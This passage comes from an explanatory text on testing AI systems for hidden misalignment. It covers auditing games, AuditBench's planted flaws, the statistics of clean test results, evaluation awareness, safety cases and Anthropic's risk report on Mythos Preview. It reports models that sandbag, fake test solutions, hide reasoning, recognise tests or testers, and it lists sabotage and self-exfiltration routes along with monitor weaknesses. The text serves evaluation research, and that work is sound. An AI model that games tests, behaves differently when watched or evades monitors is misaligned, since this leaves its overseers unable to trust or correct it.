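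Taylor and colleagues do not report a detection rate, because they had one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game. They also tried other methods after learning the answers, but they do not count these later successes as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. Testers who keep trying methods on a model whose flaw they know will probably find one that works.

Games with human investigators are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator that can start fresh each time. Its 56 models come from combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to disclose them. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions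 a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if any guess is right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when ordinary conversation was its only tool, and in 58.0% when it had the best of the 12 additional tools, which had a second AI write large batches of varied text for the model to continue. Every model tested had a planted flaw. An investigator might make many equally convincing accusations against a clean model, but AuditBench includes no clean models, so it can't measure how often that happens.

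Success depended heavily on how the models had acquired the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 documents describing the flaw, and others on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To discourage confessions, they gave the models cleaned-up answers to imitate, and also penalised some of them for answers that revealed the flaw. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for document-trained models that had only imitated clean answers to 22.2% for conversation-trained models that had also been penalised.

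On the document-trained models, the best tool reached more than 80%. On the hardest group, no tool raised the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. A team that tested its tool only on the easiest models could honestly have reported an excellent result, but a developer could have learned very little from it about a model with a different training history.

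### When good tools don't help

A tool can find the right evidence without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, the investigator never tried it. The improved version did much better, partly because it generated varied inputs automatically.

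Some tools drew the investigator away from better ideas. One supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program. When the investigator read them, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and many of those followed up leads from the summaries. With the summaries, it found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found another, withholding information that might harm animals, in 37 runs instead of 60. A tool meant to make models more honest cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the models admitted to faults they did not have.

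The investigator also sometimes missed what good evidence meant. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed towards programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for that kind of cheating. Another model became more and more excitable during a conversation, and the investigator called this flattery even though the summaries described it exactly.

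The office assistant's developers should therefore test the whole procedure. A program that detects changes to the mail settings may work perfectly on an engineer's examples, but the testers may still ignore its alerts if it produces 200 a day. They may also mistake a delayed shutdown message for a network fault. The developers could measure both problems by planting a few changes during ordinary work and counting how many the testers report. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, so the results for Haiku 4.5 may not hold for stronger models.

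### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Developers most want to find flaws that nobody planted. Success at detecting planted flaws is reassuring if they are harder to detect than natural ones, but could be misleading if they are easier.

*Three types of model organism* describes a worst-case model organism, in which the red team makes the flaw as hard to deal with as it can. The hope is that any real model will be easier, so a method that works on the organism deserves a lot of confidence. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that has learned sandbagging directly doesn't need to reason about it, which removes a clue that investigators might otherwise see. They also acknowledge that a real model could be harder, since one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist the training that restored their models' performance.

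*Three types of model organism* lists AuditBench among the worst-case collections. Sheshadri and colleagues, who built AuditBench, are less confident that their models are worst cases, because a flaw produced by training on a narrow set of examples may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides evidence for this concern. In 33 model organisms, comparing a model's internal activity before and after the extra training revealed what the training was about, even while the model was reading unrelated text. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, showed traces of cakes and cooking. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only talk to the model, and over 30 times as good at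 identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, but it sometimes kept the model from fully learning the intended material.

Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model, as *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models that made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. On a conversation test, their scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's. One model could no longer explain its decisions. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, one tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models that regained the most general ability.

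This damage can make a flaw harder to find, while the traces make it easier, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether a model organism is realistic. Wang and colleagues found that all 11 earlier projects they reviewed had checked whether the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. (AuditBench did check whether its models still followed instructions.) One of their remedies is to blend the flawed model's weights with the original's:

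*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*(original) + *q* × *W*(flawed).

The model has the full flaw at *q* = 1 and is the original model at *q* = 0. Developers can lower *q* until the model behaves normally elsewhere but still shows the flaw.

Another approach is to let the flaw develop through a realistic mistake. The office developers could reward a copy of the assistant only for finished jobs, give it access to its notification settings and see whether it learns to mute notifications. *Three types of model organism* calls these models natural. They are closer to what the developers fear, but the flaw may never appear, and if it does, nobody has a complete description of it to check the testers' answers against. The developers therefore have reason to use both kinds and report the results separately.

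A sceptic can reply that a team that found every planted flaw might still miss a natural one, because a model could represent the natural flaw very differently. Planting more flaws of the same kind would not answer this objection. Testing on flaws that arise in different ways would help, but only to the extent that they resemble the natural flaw the team needs to find.

### A template for the report

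This example is for the claim about attacks on the office assistant. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and claim | Version 4.1 with its released instructions, tools and signature checker; no outsider's text works in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Threat model | An outsider who knows the design and can write emails and files, but lacks the signing key |
| Testers | Four people from another company, whose pay did not depend on the result |
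| Access | Design documents, source code and logs, but not the model's weights |
| Failure criterion | Ten successes in 1,000 fresh attempts with one text; agreed before testing, with a referee for doubtful cases |
| Known flaws | The testers caught 7 of 10 models with planted flaws and accused 2 of 10 clean ones; five flaws came from documents and five from demonstrations |
| Effort | 160 person-hours and 3,400 texts; testing stopped when the time ran out |
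| Results | The most successful text worked twice in 1,000 fresh attempts; logs attached for every success and every doubtful case |
| Changes during testing | The developers altered the email filter on day 3, and the testers started again |
| Not tested | Instructions in Portuguese, ordering jobs longer than an hour, and several attackers working together |

The developers' claim covers Portuguese and long ordering jobs. They now have to test those conditions, remove them from the claim, or tell the company that no test supports that part of it.

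## What a clean test result shows

Suppose the developers run the missing tests, in Portuguese and on long ordering jobs, and the assistant stops every time. They now have a clean result for everything the claim covers. The first thing to check is how many trials they ran.

### The rule of three

If the assistant fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

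(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test produces no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
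|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The developers promised fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 instructions, so they need about 300,000 clean trials. If the assistant fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 474,000 trials with no second failure. If they repair the fault instead, they have to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

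By the same rule, demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Requirements of this kind prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they observed that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its target, and that the targets are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

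### Why the rule is optimistic

The rule holds only if each trial is a fresh, random draw from the situations the assistant will face. Alignment tests fail to meet this condition in several ways.

Trials often resemble each other. The developers might write 100 scenarios and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant treats every rewording of a scenario alike, they have run 100 trials rather than 10,000, and the upper limit is 3% rather than 0.03%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction,

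effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of rewordings per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *ρ* = 0.3, the 10,000 trials are worth about 326, and the limit is about 0.9%.

Rewording a question can also change the results more than testers expect. UK AISI measured how often 17 text models disclosed that they were AI systems when asked directly, and the rates ranged from 8% to 92%. Question phrasing explained 26–37% of the variance in the responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. If a team writes all its questions in one style, a clean result could be weak evidence of how a model responds to other styles.

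Tests also leave out much of what happens in real use. Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to run about a dozen kinds of alignment test on Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, these tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only when people used it. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which the automated tester could not imitate well. The short deadline also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

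Some of these behaviours were very rare. Clear cases of an early version covering up something it had done appeared in fewer than one in a million monitored coding sessions. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Testers can find a rare behaviour with fewer trials if they create situations that provoke it, but they first have to think of those situations.

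The rule also doesn't cover an adversary, who won't choose inputs at random. An untried text could work much better than any of the 3,400 that the testers tried.

A model could even exploit the difference in scale by misbehaving so seldom that a test would probably miss it. Anthropic checked whether its models could do this by asking them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, in 1% of programming tasks. That should have produced about 40 cases in 4,000 attempts. Mythos Preview produced 18 when the prompt included a recipe for making random choices, and none when it had to devise its own method. Current models therefore seem bad at this, at least when asked to do it.

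### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test usually records only whether each output was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. One way to estimate this is to send the same query many times. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in the first hundred attempts may still produce it once in 10,000.

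They found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *p* tends to shrink by about the same factor, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst query. In this invented example, the queries are forged notices telling the office assistant to ignore a shutdown instruction, and the factor is 0.8. The developers measure the first two rows and forecast the others.

| Different notices | −ln *p* for the worst one | Its chance of working |
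|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods.

Even if no single notice is likely to work, an attacker who sends enough of them may succeed. The chance of at least one success is

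1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

For a million notices that each work one time in a million, that comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this measure, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how often models with different instructions would choose self-preserving or power-seeking answers, but only on multiple-choice questions.

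A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. In the example, a forecast of 0.6% would be compatible with anything from 0.06% to 6%. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries score highest. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. If a flaw appears only after a secret password, the other queries may give no sign of it, in which case the forecast will miss it.

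*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst query among untested ones. Its dataset has 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, split into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. The forecasts were reliable, but this "deployment" was only about twice the size of the evaluation and came from the same set of queries. Real deployment is unlikely to match a test so closely.

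### Reading a clean audit

The investigators in an auditing game want to know whether a model has a hidden flaw at all. If they find nothing, Bayes' theorem shows how far that should lower the probability of a flaw. Let *π* be the probability before the audit, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate. After a clean audit,

P(flaw) = *π*(1 − *s*) / [*π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

With a prior of 20%, a sensitivity of 58% and no false alarms, this probability is 0.084/0.884, or 9.5%. The table gives the result for other values, still with no false alarms.

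| Sensitivity | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
| 35.5% | 3.3% | 13.9% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 48.7% |

A clean result from an audit with 5% sensitivity rightly does little to change anyone's mind. Even at 58% sensitivity, someone who put the chance of a flaw at 50% before the audit should still put it at nearly 30% after a clean result.

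The first two sensitivities are AuditBench's success rates with its best tool and with conversation alone. Both were measured on planted flaws, with ten guesses allowed per run. A real auditor could not make ten accusations against every model and still report a clean result. A developer who puts 58% into the formula for a real audit is therefore probably overestimating the audit's sensitivity.

Sensitivity also depends on the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. In one version, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone and in 15 of 16 using the best tools. An average across all flaws hides this difference.

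The testers of the office assistant caught 7 of 10 flawed models and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 clean ones. If those rates are right and the prior probability of a flaw is 20%, a clean audit lowers it to 0.06/0.70, or 8.6%. But with only ten flawed models tested, catching 7 is compatible with a true sensitivity of anything from about 35% to 93%. The probability of a flaw after a clean audit would then be between 17% and 2%, even if the false alarm rate were known exactly.

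Nobody has a good way to choose the prior, but people who disagree about it can still agree on how much the audit should change their odds of a flaw. A clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), whatever they were before. For the office audit, that factor is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

### When the model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a flawed model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Apollo Research calls a model's capability and tendency to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and compares it to how people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. In one of Apollo's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognised that it was being tested.

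An audit's sensitivity, the share of flawed models it catches, falls when some of those models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose an audit would catch 58% of flawed models that don't recognise the test, but half of flawed models do recognise it and behave well. The audit's sensitivity is then 29%, and a clean result lowers the probability that a model is flawed only from 20% to 15.1%. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the models that recognise the test would behave well in those trials too.

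The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show models transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Researchers from Apollo and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models did nearly as well as people, though they tended to overestimate the chance of being tested. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it doesn't show whether the model considers the question while working or then acts differently.

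To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep the rest of the situation the same. OpenAI and Apollo did this in their 2025 study by altering statements about being tested in models' written reasoning. Models took covert actions less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more often when it didn't. Part of the large fall in o3's covert actions after training may therefore be due to the model recognising the tests.

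A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. To check for this in Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. It then used a tool to translate the model's internal activity just before each reply into short descriptions in ordinary language, and had another model check the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness.

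| Turns in automated alignment tests | Share |
|---|---|
| No sign of evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Some evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken | 7.6% |

The figure per transcript is higher, because a transcript counts if even one turn shows awareness. Anthropic reports that the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. In one transcript, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium and discussed the danger of nuclear weapons, while the tool described the scene as a safety evaluation.

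As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to 465 transcripts of real coding work and found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%). This suggests the method doesn't find awareness everywhere. But most real sessions were presumably less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate might be higher in high-stakes real work. A second way of reading the model's internal activity agreed only weakly with the first, so neither gives an exact count.

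The office developers have particular reason to worry, because tests of self-preservation under threat of shutdown were among those with especially high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested. But Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on those scenarios and on others.

Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal patterns linked to awareness of tests in an earlier version of the model. As a control, it suppressed random patterns to check whether interference alone changed the model's behaviour. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more often with people trying to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If the suppression worked, this is some evidence that the ordinary tests were not badly misleading for that version.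 However, some awareness may have remained, because the model's output began to break down when the suppression was too strong.

### When the model recognises the tester

A model can also react to who seems to be using it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, mostly by changing the name, email address and job in the files that a coding assistant normally sees. The identities included well-known AI researchers, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities and ordinary members of the public.

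On average, the models behaved slightly differently towards the well-known AI researchers. They were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The difference was much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so.

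Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed this. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of trials. Across 24 models from several companies, the well-known name usually lowered confidence and grades, but newer models mentioned the user much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. (Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.)

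Zhong and colleagues don't consider the changes obviously harmful, but they worry that tests full of made-up names and companies could miss behaviour that depends on real ones. For example, the office developers might have sent every shutdown instruction from an account called "test-user". Their results then wouldn't show whether the assistant behaves differently when the instruction comes from the chief executive.

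### What testers can do about it

Testers can build tests from real work. As part of its 24-hour review, Anthropic ran the model on a week of real prompts from its own staff's coding sessions. The office developers could replay last month's jobs and insert a shutdown instruction. They would still have to make the details realistic, because a model might notice that a supplier's website never loads or that every email arrived in the same second.

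Testers can also measure how realistic a test looks to the model. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an early report on the transcript study, found a correlation of 0.8 between models' labels and people's. Testers could therefore have people remove the least convincing scenarios, then use models to find cues that people miss. They can also report results separately for trials that the model seems to recognise as tests, repeat the tests with that recognition suppressed, and vary who seems to be asking.

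The developers could then compare the test results with what happens in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young liken this to checking personality questionnaires, which are useful only if people who score as outgoing actually behave that way. If version 4.0 of the assistant delayed shutdown in 1% of tests and 5% of real jobs, the developers should be wary of a clean result for version 4.1.

Researchers disagree about how much watching real use can help. In Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, says auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such sampling doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Chiodo's method keeps the model from recognizing a test, but some of the failures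 it finds will already have done harm. A company could limit that harm by starting with small orders that it can cancel.

Nobody has a general solution to the problem of models recognising tests. Testers have to remove every clue that reveals a test, but a model disposed to misbehave needs only one reliable sign of real use. A model trained not to mention tests might still recognise them. Methods for reading a model's internal activity are promising, but researchers can't yet check them against a known correct answer. Discussing models whose reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone, Steinhardt told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

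### What makes a pass informative

A pass supports a claim when the test would probably have failed if the claim were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this severe testing and developed the idea partly from Popper's work.

The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, as when the assistant passes 1,000 independent trials that resemble ordinary use.

| If the true failure rate were | Chance of passing all 1,000 trials |
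|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Passing the test is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because the test would almost certainly have caught an assistant that failed that often. It is very weak evidence that the rate is below 0.01%, and no evidence against a flaw that appears only outside ordinary use.

This way of judging a test doesn't require a prior, so people who disagree about how likely a flaw is can still use it. But the company still needs some estimate of that likelihood when it decides whether to install the assistant, because a clean result on a severe test is less reassuring if most similar systems are flawed.

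For each clean result, the developers can work out what they would have seen if the assistant did resist shutdown in real use. If it can tell their copy of the office from the real one, it might still have stopped the same 300,000 times. A few hundred trials on replayed jobs, using a procedure that has already caught deliberately flawed versions, would provide much less evidence about rare failures but would be more likely to expose an assistant that resists shutdown only outside the copy.

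## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The company that wants to install the office assistant must now make one decision based on an argument, a proof and a large set of test results. A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into a single argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and engineers have since applied it to military aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings.

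### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which the arguments hold. A reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise, so a gap in the case counts against the developer.

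Developers usually begin with a top claim and break it into subclaims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence. Sometimes they replace a claim, such as "the system stops in the office", with one that is easier to support, such as "the system stops in realistic trials". Both steps need a side-claim, which is a reason to think the new claims adequately support the old one.

A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model's failure on 50 hacking tasks supports that claim only if the tasks resemble the attacks that matter and the model performed as well as it could.

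A defeater is a claim that, if true, would invalidate one of these steps. The developers list the defeaters they can think of and answer each one, or admit that they can't.

### A small case for the office assistant

The developers start with the top claim "Staff can stop version 4.1 before it does serious harm" and split it into three subclaims: the stop instruction reaches the assistant, the assistant doesn't talk staff out of sending it, and the assistant stops when it receives it. A reviewer objects that all three could be true while staff notice the trouble too late. The side-claim that the three subclaims together establish the top claim has therefore failed, so the developers must add a fourth subclaim or narrow the top claim. They narrow it to "Whenever staff decide to stop version 4.1, it stops."

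| Subclaim | Support | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed instruction gets through | Theorem: no command from the language model can change the notification settings, and the signature checker accepts each valid instruction once | The company runs different software from the software in the proof | The server compares the two before every job |
| The assistant doesn't talk staff out of sending one | Argument: training gave it nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown, and it reported every problem that the developers planted in 2,000 practice jobs | The model recognises practice jobs | None yet |
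| It stops when the instruction arrives | Test: 300,000 clean trials | The model recognises the trials | 500 clean trials on replayed jobs, which are more realistic |

Evaluation awareness appears in the rows for both the argument and the test because both rely on how the assistant behaved in simulations of the office. The two are therefore not fully independent support. The theorem doesn't rely on that behaviour, because the software blocks the command whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

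Suppose the developers think the three subclaims are 99%, 95% and 98% likely if the model can't recognise tests, and 99%, 70% and 80% likely if it can. As before, each figure assumes that the earlier subclaims hold. The top claim is then about 92% likely in the first case and 55% in the second.

Writing this down also helps the developers find a repair, such as adding a short, verified program that cuts off the language model as soon as the signature checker approves an instruction. If they then give the third subclaim a probability of 99%, whether or not the model recognises tests, the two totals become 93% and 69%. The second subclaim remains the weak point, because no program can yet check whether a reassuring message to staff is honest.

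### The debate-based sketch

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving work through a much harder example. An AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research and worries that it will sabotage the work, perhaps by faking results. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, retrieve something like a research paper and reset the data centre. They trained the agent through debate and continue to train it while it works.

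Their case has four main claims. Its central evidence is theory about training, which they say no earlier sketch of this kind had used.

| Claim | Support from theory | Support from experiment or observation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that suitable debaters exist within realistic limits on computation | Further training brings little improvement | Nobody can yet rule out exploration hacking, in which the agent avoids good strategies so that training won't reinforce them |
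| An agent that debates this well is nearly always right | A proof that the debate reaches nearly the same answer as an impossibly long one covering every argument | Trial debates that measure how well people judge | Nobody knows how to show that small errors won't change the answer |
| It stays that accurate in use | Further training corrects any drift | Checks that the retraining works as planned | This fails where even a few errors could be disastrous |
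| The remaining errors can't cause serious harm | An analysis of possible sabotage and a calculation of how many bad actions it takes | Outside checks that the company follows its own procedure | Subtle sabotage could build up over many runs |

The four researchers leave some evidence boxes blank, including the one for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. They call this claim "mostly a hunch". They also describe a defeater that their chosen form of debate doesn't address. A debater could define the same word differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part at a time would accept each part even though the whole argument is false.

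An invented example can illustrate the calculation that the fourth claim depends on. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and 0.1% of its actions are bad. That is an average of one bad action per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming agent could have the same average by behaving perfectly for 99 runs and taking 100 bad actions in the next. The sketch assumes the worst about what each error does, but an average error rate doesn't show when the errors occur, so the developers also need a limit on errors within each run.

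*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". For now, the sketch is useful in practice as a list of research problems. Someone who solved exploration hacking, for example, could see which part of the argument the result supports and which parts still lack evidence.

### Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company's staff were already using. It is a risk report, which estimates how dangerous the model is, but it has most of the parts of a safety case. It addresses the threat that the model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

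Anthropic examines six ways this could happen:

- The model does safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time.
- It sabotages a few important safety projects.
- It plants weaknesses in code for later models to exploit.
- It corrupts the data used to train later models.
- It copies itself to an outside server and operates there.
- It runs an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

The assessment depends on two claims. The first is that the model probably wouldn't attempt any of these, and the second is that Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably expose or stop an attempt. To support the first, Anthropic uses its alignment audit, monitored use by its own staff, checks on the training, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. To support the second, it uses the design and measured performance of its safeguards and the same tests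 of covert ability.

Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models with planted flaws, in four exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three but failed in the most recent. The model in that exercise put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, so an auditor who started fresh each time would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic's monitoring of deployed models detected the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create it. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its view that audits can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover.

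The monitors also have known weaknesses. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking them. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy, but it caught 14 of 15 kinds of attack written by a model. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find the worst weaknesses without being told about them, and acknowledges that its safeguards depend partly on secrecy.

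Anthropic's calculation doesn't show that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, as its argument about monitoring claims, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. The calculation assumes that the model decides independently at each of many opportunities, with the probability of attacking set to make exactly one attack as likely as possible. The chances of no attack, one attack and two or more are then about 37%, 37% and 26%. "None, or at least two" is therefore more likely than "exactly one", as Anthropic says, but among models that attack at all, 37/(37 + 26), or about 58%, attack only once. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because a model might attack more often than the calculation assumes.

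Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six, and puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It lists 21 mitigating factors across the six and rates 11 moderate, 10 weak and none strong. The low overall estimate therefore depends on how well these factors work together. Anthropic also reports finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says that the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

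### The step that carries the most weight

Anthropic found no evidence of a hidden harmful goal in its audit of Mythos Preview or in its staff's use of the model. It considers three explanations: the model has no such goal, it hid the goal, or nothing brought the goal out. To set aside the second explanation, Anthropic relies on tests suggesting that the model is bad at keeping secrets. The monitoring pillar depends on the same conclusion, because monitors that read a model's reasoning catch much less if the model can plan without writing its plan down.

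Anthropic doesn't say which step matters most, but the best candidate is the claim that the model has little ability to act covertly. If that claim is false, both pillars lose much of their support, though some safeguards would remain, such as human code review and limits on network traffic.

The evidence for the claim is decent. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a secret second task to complete without a monitor noticing. When the model reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. The paraphrase would probably have destroyed any code hidden in the original wording.

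A model that could hide its intentions, however, would have a reason to do badly on tests of hiding. Anthropic thinks such deliberate underperformance is unlikely, partly because scores on these tests have changed plausibly from one model to the next. But Mythos Preview did worse than its less capable predecessor at keeping a password secret and at taking an action very rarely, which Anthropic calls surprising. Anthropic answers that it would expect to see signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the model can't conceal its reasoning, which the tests are supposed to show.

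Training may also have made the model's reasoning less revealing. A technical error gave the programs that score the model access to its private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know how much effect this had. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on another Anthropic report, from August 2026, also lists exposure of models' reasoning to grading among the problems it covers.

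### How lines of evidence add up

Several imperfect checks can provide strong evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the office developers have three ways of looking for a hidden flaw: an audit, a monitor on training and a monitor on real jobs. Each catches 60% of flawed models and never accuses a clean one. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss a flawed model is 0.4³, or 6.4%. With a prior probability of 20%, three clean results lower the probability of a flaw to

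0.2 × 0.064 / (0.2 × 0.064 + 0.8) ≈ 1.6%.

Now suppose that all three checks assume a flawed model will reveal something in its written reasoning, and that some flawed models never do. Call their share *h*. Every check misses these models. Each check still catches 60% of flawed models overall, so it must catch 0.6/(1 − *h*) of the others. If the checks are independent for those others, the chance that all three miss a flawed model is

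*h* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − 0.6/(1 − *h*))³.

| Flawed models that evade every check | Chance that all three checks miss a flawed model | Probability of a flaw after three clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 9.1% |

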